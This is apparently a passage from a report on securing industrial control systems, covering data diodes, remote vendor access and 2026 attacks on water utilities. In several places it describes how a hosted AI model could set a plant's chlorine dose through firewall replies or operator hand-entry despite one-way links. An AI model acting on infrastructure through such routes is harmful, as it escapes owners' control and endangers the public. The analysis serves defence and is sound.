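| Comparitech | 179 | Modbus devices left after screening 311 responses for decoys |
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Nearly 70,000 | Exposed OT, 2025 |
| Censys | About 134,000 | Distinct hosts, early 2026 |
| Bitsight | About 170,000 | Devices using 15 protocols, monthly average for 2025 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Nearly 20 million | "OT-related devices" |

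The lowest figure comes from Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk*, which covers a single protocol and excludes anything hosted in a cloud, on the assumption that real PLCs are rarely there. The academic count comes from Rodda and Mavroudis's *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025). Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026) gives the Bitsight figure and reports that a projected rise to 200,000 had not happened. The 20 million in Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026) is about 150 times the Censys figure, and the label "OT-related" must account for most of the difference.

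The Censys count is probably the most useful of these, because the company has continued it for several years and published a correction. It doesn't cover equipment that an intruder can reach only through an office network, so a factory with a completely flat network behind a single internet firewall would add nothing to the 134,000.

Even so, some of the exposed equipment is important. In July 2026, CISA warned that attackers were changing passwords and addresses on exposed PLCs at water and wastewater systems, which led to boil-water notices.

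### The eight connectivity principles

The NCSC and its partners describe their eight principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. At the water works, the principles would mean roughly the following.

1. Balance risks and opportunities: write down why each connection exists before building it.
2. Limit exposure: let the plant open the connections, and switch on occasional ones only when someone needs them.
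3. Centralise and standardise connections: send all outside access through one well-kept gateway instead of giving each supplier its own.
4. Use standardised and secure protocols: replace basic Modbus with a version that checks who sent a message.
5. Harden the boundary: keep the firewall up to date, remove default passwords and require a second proof of identity at login.
6. Limit the impact of compromise: stop an intruder in one zone from moving easily to the next.
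7. Log and monitor all connectivity: keep a record of who connected to the SCADA server and what they did.
8. Establish an isolation plan: know in advance which cables to pull and what will stop working.

Patrick Miller makes a strong argument for the third principle in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*. He points out that owners can't patch control systems within three days of a new flaw, however fast attackers become, so the only timeline they control is how long equipment stays exposed. He recommends putting all of it behind a single managed chokepoint. A mistake at the chokepoint, such as the contractor's forgotten rule, then affects everything behind it, but this is probably still better than having twelve unchecked gateways, as long as someone checks the chokepoint.

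Monitoring matters because a firewall at the edge of a zone can't inspect messages between two machines inside it. An intruder who controls the SCADA server can send the PLC a wrong set point, and rule 1 will allow it like any other. Many plants would have trouble noticing. In the 2025 SANS survey, Christopher found that only 20% of respondents had full detection coverage at level 3 (the site-wide systems) and 10% at level 2 (where the operators' screens are). In 56% of Dragos's penetration tests, defenders failed to spot testers using the network's own administration tools. NERC has written a standard, CIP-015, on monitoring inside the perimeter for the North American high-voltage grid.

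The gap between confidence and practice seems widest in isolation plans. According to Zorz, every industrial security chief who responded to the 2026 SANS survey expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of the office network, and 38% expected to run indefinitely with the control systems cut off. Only 14% reported routine technical testing. This group was smaller than the main sample, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

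### Zero trust and the equipment that can't take part

A built-in weakness of zones is that machines inside one tend to trust each other. Zero trust is a design approach that replaces this trust with checks on who or what sent each request and whether that sender may do what it asks, even if the request comes from a machine in the same zone. Under full zero trust, the dosing PLC would reject a new set point, even from the SCADA server's address, unless the message carried valid proof of identity and that identity had permission to change the dose.

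A PLC using basic Modbus cannot check any proof. Owners keep such equipment for decades, and replacing it can mean stopping the process and testing everything again. They usually compromise by putting a newer device, a protocol gateway, in front of the PLC to inspect incoming messages. The PLC still accepts any message that reaches it, but it is now connected only to the gateway. The NCSC regards segmentation around obsolete equipment as a temporary measure and wants a timetable for replacement, but at many plants the measure could easily remain in place for fifteen years.

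Plant engineers also worry about uptime, with good reason. Suppose the server that verifies identities fails at 3 a.m. and an operator needs to stop a chlorine pump. The control system can either refuse the command, which could be dangerous, or accept commands without checking who sent them, which gives intruders a reason to make the server fail. An office system can usually refuse access until morning, but a plant needs a fallback, such as a physical stop button at the pump. The NCSC accepts that encryption may be impractical in safety applications where timing is critical, but asks owners to document these cases as exceptions.

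Checking every message inside the plant also takes money and a lot of staff time. When Christopher asked what had prevented organisations from fully securing remote access to their plants, 60% cited a lack of internal resources such as time, budget or personnel, and 46% cited limited compatibility with old systems. The question covered only remote access, but both obstacles would apply at least as strongly to checking every message. A small water works with one engineer may do better to spend an afternoon deleting its over-broad firewall rules than to start a zero-trust project it can't finish.

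### Premise 1 behind a firewall

An owner with a firewall might defend a weaker form of premise 1, that no machine on the internet can open a connection to the control equipment. This is probably false for tens of thousands of exposed devices, but it could well be true of a carefully run plant. Blocking these connections is useful because it keeps out anyone who is merely scanning for open PLCs.

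The plant's firewall does not shut out a hosted model that the owner has connected to the office network. Suppose the planning program at the water works starts getting its chlorine target from a model in a data centre instead of from the chemist. The program leaves the number on the target server as before, and the SCADA server collects it within the hour. The firewall needs no new rule, and nothing on the internet has opened a connection to the plant, yet the model can now set the dose anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. To prevent this at the boundary, the owner would have to give up rule 5 or install hardware that cannot carry a reply.

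## Data diodes and other one-way links

A data diode is hardware that physically lets data travel in only one direction. If the water works put one between its plant historian and the copy in the buffer network, readings would still reach the manager's dashboard, but nothing could come back along that cable, whatever the firewall's rules allowed. This fits premise 2, that a connection lets data out and no commands in. But owners and vendors also use "one-way" for several arrangements that do let commands in.

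### How a diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has a laser for sending light and a detector for receiving it at each end. A data diode has only a laser at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end, joined by a single fibre. An intruder who takes over the computer on the receiving side can't send data back through the diode because that side has no light source.

Most software can't use a one-way link directly. Under TCP, the protocol behind most network traffic, two programs first exchange messages to set up a connection, and the sender transmits no data until it gets a reply. A diode therefore needs a proxy server on each side, a computer that stands in for the machine at the far end. A chlorine reading of 0.9 milligrams per litre, for example, would cross the link through these two proxies.

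1. The plant historian sends the reading to the plant-side proxy over a normal two-way connection, and the proxy acknowledges it.
2. The proxy puts the reading into a numbered packet, adds a checksum (a short value computed from the contents, which reveals damage) and passes it to the laser.
3. The laser sends the packet down the fibre as pulses of light, and the detector picks them up.
4. The office-side proxy recomputes the checksum. If it matches, the proxy writes 0.9 into the copy of the historian.
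5. The dashboard looks up the value in the copy over another normal two-way connection.

Proxies can imitate more than a historian. *Securing The Digital Nuclear Generation Perimeter*, a product page from the vendor Waterfall Security, describes gateways that replicate servers, emulate industrial devices and translate plant data into cloud formats. A program in the office could treat the office-side proxy as if it were the dosing PLC. If the program sent a new set point, the proxy might accept the message, but the PLC would never receive it.

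Some one-way links are much simpler than data diodes. Many sensors report a reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. On a chlorine sensor with a range of 0 to 5 milligrams per litre, for example, a reading of 0.9 produces a current of about 6.9 milliamps. An isolating amplifier can copy that current to a second system without letting the second system affect the first. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, lists analogue interfaces among the one-way methods for passing plant data to a separate network for maintenance and diagnostics. Each reading usually needs its own pair of wires, so the method suits a handful of important values.

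### Sending without an acknowledgement

On a two-way link, the receiver confirms which packets have arrived and the sender repeats the rest. With a diode, the office-side proxy can detect a missing packet from the numbering but cannot request it, so the plant-side proxy has to send enough extra data in advance to make up for losses.

Suppose the link loses one packet in 10,000. A sensor that reports every 5 seconds sends 17,280 readings a day, so about two go missing, and a new reading replaces each one 5 seconds later. The same loss rate is a serious problem for a file, because one missing packet can make the whole file unusable. The chance that every packet of a 10,000-packet file arrives is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%.

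If the proxy sends every packet twice, traffic doubles, and the file is incomplete only if both copies of some packet are lost. If losses are independent, the chance of that is one in 100 million for any given packet, and the whole file arrives about 99.99% of the time. An error-correcting code is almost as reliable and adds less traffic. In a simple version, the proxy adds one extra packet to every ten, computed so that the receiver can rebuild any single missing packet from the others. A group then fails only if it loses at least two of its 11 packets, so the receiver can recover all 1,000 groups about 99.95% of the time, with only 10% more traffic.

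In practice, packets are often lost in bursts. If the office-side proxy restarts and is down for five minutes, it misses every packet sent in that time, including any second copies sent soon after the first. The plant can address this by spacing the copies out, for example by resending the whole day's data at night.

A silent failure is harder to deal with because the acknowledgement in step 1 shows only that the reading reached the plant-side proxy. The historian's log would look normal even if somebody had cut the fibre. The office-side proxy can raise an alarm when regular test signals stop arriving, but a person then has to phone the plant.

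### Links that only look one-way

A firewall rule that allows only outbound connections is the setup most likely to be mistaken for a one-way link, but the reply can still carry a command, such as a new chlorine target. If the SCADA server sends readings to a hosted model and applies whatever set point the model returns, the model controls the dose. Equipment that connects out to its manufacturer's cloud often works the same way.

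Owners can also make a link one-way through software settings. The simplest form, according to the NCSC, combines UDP, a protocol that doesn't need replies, with a network policy that enforces the direction. A hosted model couldn't send anything back over this link while the settings held. But the hardware can still carry traffic both ways, so a configuration mistake, or an intruder who gains control of the firewall, could allow return traffic. The NCSC suggests considering hardware controls for high-threat or high-risk sites, and notes that nobody can accidentally re-enable two-way traffic on a diode.

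Two diodes facing opposite ways form a two-way link. A hosted model could receive readings through one and send a set point through the other, and the set point would take effect if software in the plant acted on it. The NCSC calls this design an "anti-pattern" when it relies on software on the trusted side to process the untrusted data. For owners who need traffic in both directions, the agency describes "cross-domain" systems, in which hardware checks the structure of incoming data before any software reads it. This protects against malformed messages that exploit a flaw in the software, but a correctly formatted set point with the wrong value would probably pass.

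Even a single diode may not block commands from outside, because owners sometimes point one inward, for instance to feed logs into an isolated security-monitoring network without letting data out. A model outside an inward-facing diode could send commands through it but would get no feedback on their effects.

Some manufacturers sell one-way gateways whose direction a person or a timer can switch. An owner might set one to let data in for ten minutes each night for updates, but a command could enter just as easily during that time. An outside model can't reverse a gateway that requires a physical key at the site unless someone turns the key, but an intruder may be able to reverse one that software controls.

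Product names are little help in telling these devices apart. NIST's *Data Diode*, a glossary entry, gives "unidirectional gateway" as another name for a diode. Owl Cyber Defense (2020), which makes diodes, says gateways are a different and weaker product, built on technology originally designed for two-way communication. Waterfall Security, which makes gateways, says a gateway is a diode with added protocol connectors, server replication and management software. Each company's definition favors its own product. A buyer would do better to check whether anything on the receiving side can physically transmit than to rely on the label.

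### The rule for US nuclear plants

US nuclear plants are the strictest well-documented users of one-way links. A 2009 regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, requires them to protect digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness from cyber attacks (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2026). The regulation does not prescribe diodes, which appear in guidance on how to comply. Each plant writes a cybersecurity plan for the NRC to approve, typically based on an industry template or the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), known as Regulatory Guide 5.71.

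The guide's model design has five security levels, numbered in the opposite direction to the usual industrial scheme, so Level 4 is the most protected. It holds equipment for safety and security functions, and any support systems whose compromise would harm those functions. The levels roughly follow the plant's physical security areas, from the vital area at the centre to the public area outside. In the NRC's 2022 draft of the current version, data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not in the other direction. An internet-hosted model could therefore receive readings passed down through the levels, but to reach Level 4, its commands would have to cross two boundaries that allow no upward flow.

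The draft allows some flexibility in its one-way rule. A hardware link, with a transmitter in the higher level and a receiver in the lower one, is the "preferred" way to enforce the direction, which leaves room for others. The same list of design features also lets lower-level equipment start communications with critical equipment at a higher level, by exception, if the plant provides a complete justification and a risk analysis. It is unclear how this exception fits with one-way flow. It would make most sense at the outermost boundaries, but the clause doesn't limit it to them.

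The regulation covers the reactor's safety systems and, under a 2010 Commission decision, power-generating equipment that could affect reactivity, the state of the nuclear chain reaction. It does not cover equipment beyond the plant's first connection to the outside power system.

The NRC also warns that "use of a data diode alone does not provide adequate protection". An attacker might get around the diode through a supplier, a portable drive, a wireless connection or a person on site. Software updates still have to get in, and the NRC accepts a route for them that bypasses the diode if staff make sure the file contains no known malware and that nobody altered it on the way. Staff should also trace every connection from a critical device to its end point, which might reveal a forgotten modem.

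It is hard to judge from public records how well all this has worked. By June 2026, no plant had ever made a notification under the NRC's dedicated rule for cyber events, but plants had reported incidents through the general safety and security channels instead.

### New reactors and remote operation

Some developers of small reactors hope to run them with few staff on site, or to operate several from one control room. An operator in another city would need to send commands to the reactor, but strict one-way flow out of Level 4 would prevent this.

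The NRC has begun to accommodate such designs. A newer regulation, 10 CFR 73.110, scales the required protection to the possible consequences of a cyber attack, so a reactor that could do little harm can have lighter controls. The NRC developed it for the advanced-reactor licensing framework it finalised in March 2026. Three months later, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed letting new applicants under the older licensing routes choose this regulation too, with public comments due by 27 July. The proposal would also cut about 19% of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71, although operating plants would still maintain their existing plans.

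The NRC's draft guide accompanying the proposal, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), is less strict about diodes. Its section on network architecture says only that they "may be used" to limit how far a zone extends, and refers readers to Regulatory Guide 5.71. The guide accepts that remote monitoring, access or control may be necessary. An owner who wanted remote operation, autonomous operation or AI would have to confirm that the plant's defences were sufficient, first by working through what an attacker might do and then by analysing the individual systems. Remote access must not open a wired or wireless pathway for any stage of an attack that leads to an accident or an intrusion.

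That condition might be hard to meet for a link that carries commands across a public network, but an owner could in principle satisfy it with a two-way connection. Premise 2 would then be false for that reactor, and the reactor's safety from outside commands would depend on whether the analysis was right. At an older plant with a hardware diode, that safety depends partly on the absence of a laser, which is much easier to check.

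### What an owner gives up

Losing remote repair is probably the largest drawback of a diode. Fortiphyd's *Data diode*, a training company's glossary entry, notes that diodes are not always practical where remote access is needed. At the water works, the pump's manufacturer could see from the vibration readings that a setting was wrong, but would have to send a technician or talk an operator through the change by phone. Staff would have to carry in every update by hand. Any plant machine that relied on a server in the office would need a replacement server on the plant's side of the diode.

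Diodes also conflict with central staffing. If the owner of ten water works put a diode at the edge of each one, operators in a shared control room could monitor the dosing pumps but not stop them. The owner could instead treat the control room and all ten works as one plant network and put a single diode between that network and the office. This would keep out a hosted model connected to the office, but it would not protect the links between the sites, which would all be on the plant side of the diode.

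A diode also costs more than a firewall rule, which is nearly free if the owner already has the firewall. The owner must buy the one-way hardware, two proxies and software for each protocol, and maintain it all. Owl Cyber Defense describes a US infrastructure operator that replaced a gateway of ten components plus supporting equipment with three Owl components. This is a vendor's marketing account, but even three components may be a burden for a site with one engineer.

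The NCSC points out that an owner who has to isolate a site in a crisis may be able to leave a diode link running. People outside could then still see readings such as the chlorine level after staff had cut every other connection.

### A person who acts on the model's advice

A diode can't stop an operator from typing in a chlorine target that a hosted model has recommended. The next readings go out through the diode and show the effect, so the model can use them to recommend another change. This feedback is much better than the model would get if an engineer carried its program across an air gap, because the readings arrive live and the only slow step is the operator entering each change.

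How much protection this step gives depends on whether the operator uses any judgment. An operator who can see the same sensor on the screen and knows the recent weather has a good chance of noticing a strange target. But if the works' procedure is to enter the recommended number every hour, the operator is only doing by hand what rule 5 did automatically, and the model sets the dose even though the diode is working. Even then, the operator might balk at a target of 30, and couldn't enter a hundred changes a minute.

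### Premise 2 and the missing laser

Premise 2 is true of a link with an outward-facing diode, and it is the only premise an owner can make true by buying equipment. It is false of an outbound-only firewall whenever software in the plant acts on the replies. The premise is best supported for equipment inside the two innermost levels of US nuclear plants. Elsewhere, an owner's statement that data "only goes out" is weak evidence until someone has inspected the hardware.

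A diode also blocks incoming traffic on only one cable. If the pump's manufacturer insists on logging in remotely to fix problems, the owner has to provide a second connection that lets commands in.

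## Remote access by vendors, integrators and operators

Remote access is any way for a person or program outside a site to log in to equipment inside it. Unlike the historian's feed to the office, which carries readings out, a remote login is usually meant to let somebody change something.

### Why outsiders log in

The manufacturer of a dosing pump may make remote diagnosis a condition of the warranty. If the pump stops at night, a technician 600 kilometres away can read the fault record within minutes and correct a setting, while a visit would take a day.

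Specialists are also scarce. Small utilities often hire an integrator, a contractor that designs, wires and programs control systems for many customers. Suppose an integrator looks after 50 water works, each with two faults a year. Visiting the site for every fault would take one engineer about 100 days, nearly half a working year. If the engineer could fix each fault remotely in an hour, the work would take two and a half weeks.

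Many sites have no staff. A lift station, which pumps sewage uphill so it can flow on to the treatment plant, is often little more than a pit, two pumps and a roadside cabinet. A city may have dozens, and operators monitor and control them from one room.

Security Magazine, summarising an alert from CISA and the US National Security Agency, adds that companies have outsourced instrumentation, maintenance and in some cases the operation of the process itself. Where operation is outsourced, an outsider logs in to run the process.

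### Four ways to reach the dosing pump

The most carefully managed method combines a virtual private network (VPN), which is an encrypted tunnel across the internet, with a jump host in the buffer network. The pump's manufacturer might use it as follows to correct a setting.

1. The technician phones the works, and the operator switches on the technician's account for two hours.
2. The technician opens the tunnel with a password and a one-time code from a phone.
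3. The tunnel ends at the jump host, so the technician's laptop never connects to the PLC.
4. The technician logs in to the jump host and opens the pump's configuration software there. The firewall lets the jump host connect to that one PLC.
5. The operator watches the session on a second screen and can end it at any time.
6. After two hours the account switches itself off.

Desktop-sharing software is much simpler. A program on a plant computer keeps a connection open to the software company's servers, and anyone with the right account or password can see the screen and move the mouse. CISA (2023), a guide published with the FBI and other agencies, covers both the legitimate uses of such software and its abuse. Because the program is legitimate, antivirus software is unlikely to block it.

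With a cloud broker, the manufacturer installs a small gateway beside the pump, and the gateway connects out to the manufacturer's cloud. Technicians log in to the cloud, which joins their session to the gateway's connection. The owner has very little to maintain, but an intruder who breaks into the broker may reach every customer.

The cheapest way to provide remote access is to wire a cellular modem directly to the PLC. If the phone company gives the modem a public internet address and the modem forwards all incoming traffic to the PLC, anyone on the internet can try to connect to it.

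| Means of access | What an intruder has to defeat | Who could notice or stop a session |
|---|---|---|
| VPN and supervised jump host | Password, one-time code, second login, limited hours | The operator, during the session |
| Desktop-sharing software | One account or password, plus a one-time code if the owner requires it | Whoever is at the screen |
| Manufacturer's cloud broker | A technician's account, or the broker itself | Mainly the manufacturer |
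| Cellular modem on the PLC | The modem's password and the PLC's, if they have any | Possibly nobody |

These are typical arrangements, and a poorly maintained VPN can be worse than a well-maintained broker. An intruder who gets through any of them can do whatever the technician can. Most of the incidents Dragos has handled involved stolen logins for VPNs and jump hosts, so the second factor and limited access hours matter more than the tunnel's encryption.

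Desktop-sharing software and cloud brokers open their connections from inside the plant, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop them.

### The April advisory

On 7 April 2026, before the summer's attacks on North American water systems, the FBI, CISA and other agencies issued a public warning about the least protected of these arrangements. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) said that a group linked to Iran had been disrupting internet-connected PLCs since at least March. The victims included local governments, water utilities and energy companies. EPA (2026), the US environmental and drinking water regulator, said organisations had reported wiped configurations, tampering with sensors through software, and disrupted operator screens.

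The group connected from rented servers, using the manufacturers' own programming software. Such a connection looks much like one from the integrator if the PLC is poorly configured.

The agencies updated the advisory on 22 July to report that the attackers had copied programs out of PLCs, then altered or deleted parts of them. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to the operators. At one US site, the attackers' program kept the ordinary logic working but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. In at least one case, the attackers had also installed remote-login software on victims' modems, which gave them their own remote access.

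### Minnesota, 26 and 27 July

Four days after the update, an attack reached the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to the state, which described the attack as coordinated (City of Minnetonka, *Minnetonka utilities not impacted by cyberattack*, 2026). The state's IT agency later explained that a system counted as affected if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone lost water (Stengle and Tucker, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, 2026).

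Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, was hit hardest. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a local operator found on Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. The attackers had shut down the controls, which stopped the well and the treatment plant. The city still had water in its tower, and it asked residents to use as little as possible for a few hours.

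Braham's staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). The water tower usually holds enough for two days, so the city had plenty of time. The city found no physical damage and no effect on water quality, according to WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*. The backup and the stored water did most to limit the harm, and neither depends on keeping intruders out.

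An outage in Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 near Minneapolis, began at about 12:30 a.m. on a Monday. CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) reports that fourteen lift stations went offline and two water towers stopped sending pressure readings. The City of Plymouth's *News & Updates* said the problem affected only equipment that used cellular connections. Crews disconnected the compromised PLCs from the cellular network and ran the sites by hand, and the city restored communications by Tuesday afternoon. Water levels and quality stayed normal throughout.

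Two other cities publicly disclosed incidents. South St. Paul's involved technology that ran part of its water utility. Maple Plain declared a local emergency on 27 July and ended it two days later (City of Maple Plain, 2026).

Michigan was also attacked and reported nine affected systems, all of which kept operating safely, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). All the incidents the FBI had seen in this wave involved two lines of Rockwell Automation PLCs.

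In most cases the attackers changed the PLC's network address, which cut it off from the SCADA server, and set a new password, which locked out the staff. If the PLC only reported a tank level, the operators lost a reading, but if it ran a pump, the pump might stop or keep running. The FBI and EPA list flooding and loss of pressure among the results. Pressure keeps groundwater from seeping in through leaks in the pipes, so a utility that loses it may have to tell customers to boil their water.

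At least one organisation also found that someone had modified its PLC programs, after staff noticed discrepancies across several sites. An altered program is harder to deal with than a changed password, which staff discover as soon as they try to log in, because it may run normally until a missing alarm is needed. The agencies therefore advise checking backups for malicious logic before restoring them.

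### The modems nobody had listed

CISA (2026) warned on 30 July that the targets included cellular modems installed by operators, vendors or integrators, and that these might not show up in any records or routine scans. It included utilities with mature security programmes in this warning. A utility that scans only its own internet addresses will miss these modems.

On 21 August CISA reported that it had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, "commonly via programmable logic controllers (PLCs) connected directly to a cellular modem" (quoted in Food Manufacturing, *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, 2026). Many had no firewall or gateway in front of them, according to Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026).

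It is unclear whether "systems" in this count means utilities or individual installations. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives the figure as a number of utilities, but CISA's wording allows either, and one utility can have many installations. Plymouth alone had compromised PLCs at 16 sites. Even if the count means utilities, 100 is about 0.2% of the roughly 50,000 US water systems that serve homes all year. The count also covers only activity that CISA observed, and a utility that doesn't know about its modem is unlikely to report an attack on it.

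SecureWorld also relays CISA's statement that none of the attacks caused significant disruption. CISA had earlier reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. Both statements can be true if "significant" means harm on a regional scale, but households that had to boil their water might consider that disruption significant.

Accounts of how the equipment came to be exposed repeatedly mention contractors. The FBI and EPA found that third parties had supplied similar network set-ups to several victims. An integrator that finds a cheap design tends to install it for every customer, so an attacker who learns to get into one site can get into the rest the same way. *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) says contractors who configure small utilities' systems often leave default or weak passwords in place.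 *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that contractors may have connected most of the exposed water controllers without the utilities realising it, though nobody seems to have traced each modem to the person who fitted it.

Attackers can also target suppliers. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reports that in August intruders leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control systems to water utilities, and that a ransomware group called Barracuda claimed responsibility. One security executive told the magazine that the files included customers' configurations, which might help an attacker already using AI to write attack scripts. The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks* reports that the FBI told Micro-Comm the breach was opportunistic,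 and that the company advised customers to change their passwords as a precaution. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the files against a water utility.

### What investigators have confirmed

The US government has officially attributed two campaigns against PLCs to Iran-linked groups. In the first, which began in November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers broke into Israeli-made controllers and compromised at least 75 devices. The FBI and its partners tied that group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Seven US agencies assess that an Iranian-affiliated group carried out the second campaign, which is described in the April advisory. Neither attribution covers the attack on Minnesota.

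The public evidence for Minnesota is weaker. As of the end of July, the FBI had not named a culprit. According to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), US intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was likely responsible but had not reached a definitive conclusion. President Trump blamed state officials without offering evidence. State investigators saw similarities in the incidents' timing and technology but had not determined whether the same culprit was behind them all.

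Paganini's *CISA Urges Utilities to Remove Internet-Exposed PLCs After Minnesota Attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Tenable called the pattern consistent with CyberAv3ngers. On 30 November, *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, blamed the group for a sustained campaign against exposed water and energy controllers in the US and the UK. Unit 42's finding is not an official one about Minnesota.

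Iran is probably the best guess. The timing fits, because the United States had been at war with Iran since February, and so does the choice of target. But the PLC models in the July advisory differ from those in the late-July attacks, and most of the late-July attackers changed passwords and addresses instead of rewriting safety logic. Anyone can search for exposed controllers, so a similar target is weak evidence of the same attacker.

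### Saint-Noël

On 23 July, three days before the Minnesota attack, someone got into the controls of the drinking-water plant in Saint-Noël, a Quebec village of fewer than 400 people, and began raising the chlorine level. The alarms had been switched off. The plant then automatically went into a protective shutdown and the water stayed clean, according to *Pro-Russia Hackers Mocked Canada's Slow Hunt for Them, Widened the Attacks* (Cooper, 2026).

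A pro-Russian group called Z-Pentest Alliance posted video of the intrusion the next day. Radio-Canada reported on 12 August that Quebec and federal investigators were examining the case and a second one at a water facility in Georgetown, Ontario. The video is fairly good evidence that the group had access or knew who did, but its responsibility is still a claim, not a finding by investigators. The case shows what a remote intruder can do to a chlorine dose, but not which kind of connection failed, because Cooper doesn't say how the intruder got in.

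The shutdown deserves more attention than the video because it kept bad water from leaving the plant even though an intruder had write access to the chlorine controls and had silenced the warnings. Whether this should reassure other owners depends on where the shutdown logic was. If it was in the PLC that the intruder could reach, a more thorough attacker might have removed it, as the Iran-linked group did elsewhere. A separate chlorine sensor that cuts the pump's power through its own relay, with no network connection, would be out of reach of any remote login.

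### Three earlier cases

In December 2015, attackers used the control software of three Ukrainian electricity distributors to open substation breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Months earlier, they had entered the companies' office networks through malicious email attachments and collected staff logins for the VPN, which did not require a second factor. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. In 2020, the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

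The 2021 incident at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, shouldn't count as a known attack. That February, the local sheriff announced that someone had used desktop-sharing software to raise the plant's sodium hydroxide setting from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the pointer moving and put the setting back at once. Two years later, the former city manager said the cause had probably been an employee's mistake, and the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Whoever made the change, the incident shows that the plant could not easily tell an intruder from a colleague, which is a weakness of shared logins.

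In Poland on 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million people. They entered the wind and solar sites through internet-facing firewall and VPN devices that did not require multi-factor authentication. They damaged the equipment that links the sites to the grid operator, which could no longer monitor or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program meant to erase data, and the heating stayed on. Poland's national computer emergency response team and the cybersecurity company ESET pointed to different Russian state groups.

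The owners in Ukraine and Poland had the kind of gateways that US agencies now recommend to water utilities. Those gateways failed because they required only a password.

### Rules for the grid and none like them for water

NERC's standard CIP-005 has set binding rules for remote sessions on the North American grid since July 2016. NERC rates control systems as high, medium or low impact, according to how much harm their loss or misuse could do to the grid. People who log in remotely to high-impact systems, or to medium-impact ones with outside network connections, must go through an intermediate system such as a jump host, use an encrypted connection to reach it, and prove their identity with at least two factors.

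In October 2020 NERC added a requirement to be able to identify active vendor sessions and disconnect them, including sessions between two programs. The rule on intermediate systems applies to access that a person initiates and excludes automatic communication between systems, so it might not cover an AI agent that exchanges data with a control system on a schedule. A version in force since October 2022 extends the vendor controls to the systems that control electronic and physical access.

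Low-impact sites, such as many smaller power plants and substations, had no specific rule on vendor remote access until CIP-003-9 took effect on 1 April 2026. Their owners must now have ways to determine when a vendor has remote access, disable that access, and detect known or suspected malicious traffic in it. The standard does not require vendors to use a jump host or a second authentication factor. Its controls also work only if the owner knows the access exists, and NERC does not require an inventory of individual low-impact devices. The owner of a small substation could therefore miss a modem that a contractor forgot to mention, as happened at a lift station.

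US water utilities have no federal equivalent. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including those to electronic systems, but it does not require any particular protection for remote access. Braham is too small for the law to apply. In 2023 the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to the inspections that states already carry out, but Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement.

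The response to the July attacks has consisted largely of advice and proposals. In August, CISA issued its guidance on finding exposed equipment. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported growing support that month for minimum standards and more money. According to ASIS International, Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition called for a binding directive on OT security, and former CISA director Jen Easterly asked Congress for at least $3 billion in state and local grants. CISA's binding directives apply to federal civilian agencies, so a directive on OT security would not by itself bind towns.

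Money may matter as much as law. In the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026), Braham's mayor, Nate George, says that another employee or new security technology would strain the city's budget. A rule modelled on CIP-005 would require a gateway, a jump host and someone to maintain both, which would be difficult for a two-person public works department.

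### The case for keeping a managed connection

After an attack through a modem, the obvious remedy is to disconnect everything permanently. Braham disconnected its treatment plant, and George says nobody can now change anything there without being inside the building. This keeps out every remote intruder, and a small plant with a large tower might be able to operate this way.

It would be much harder in Plymouth. If staff had to inspect 14 lift stations and two towers every four hours, they would make 96 visits a day. At half an hour each, including the drive, those visits would fill six eight-hour shifts. Between visits, nobody would know that a pump had failed until sewage overflowed. Remote monitoring is itself a safety measure at sites like these, and an owner who gives it up trades the risk of an intruder for a higher chance that an ordinary fault will go unnoticed.

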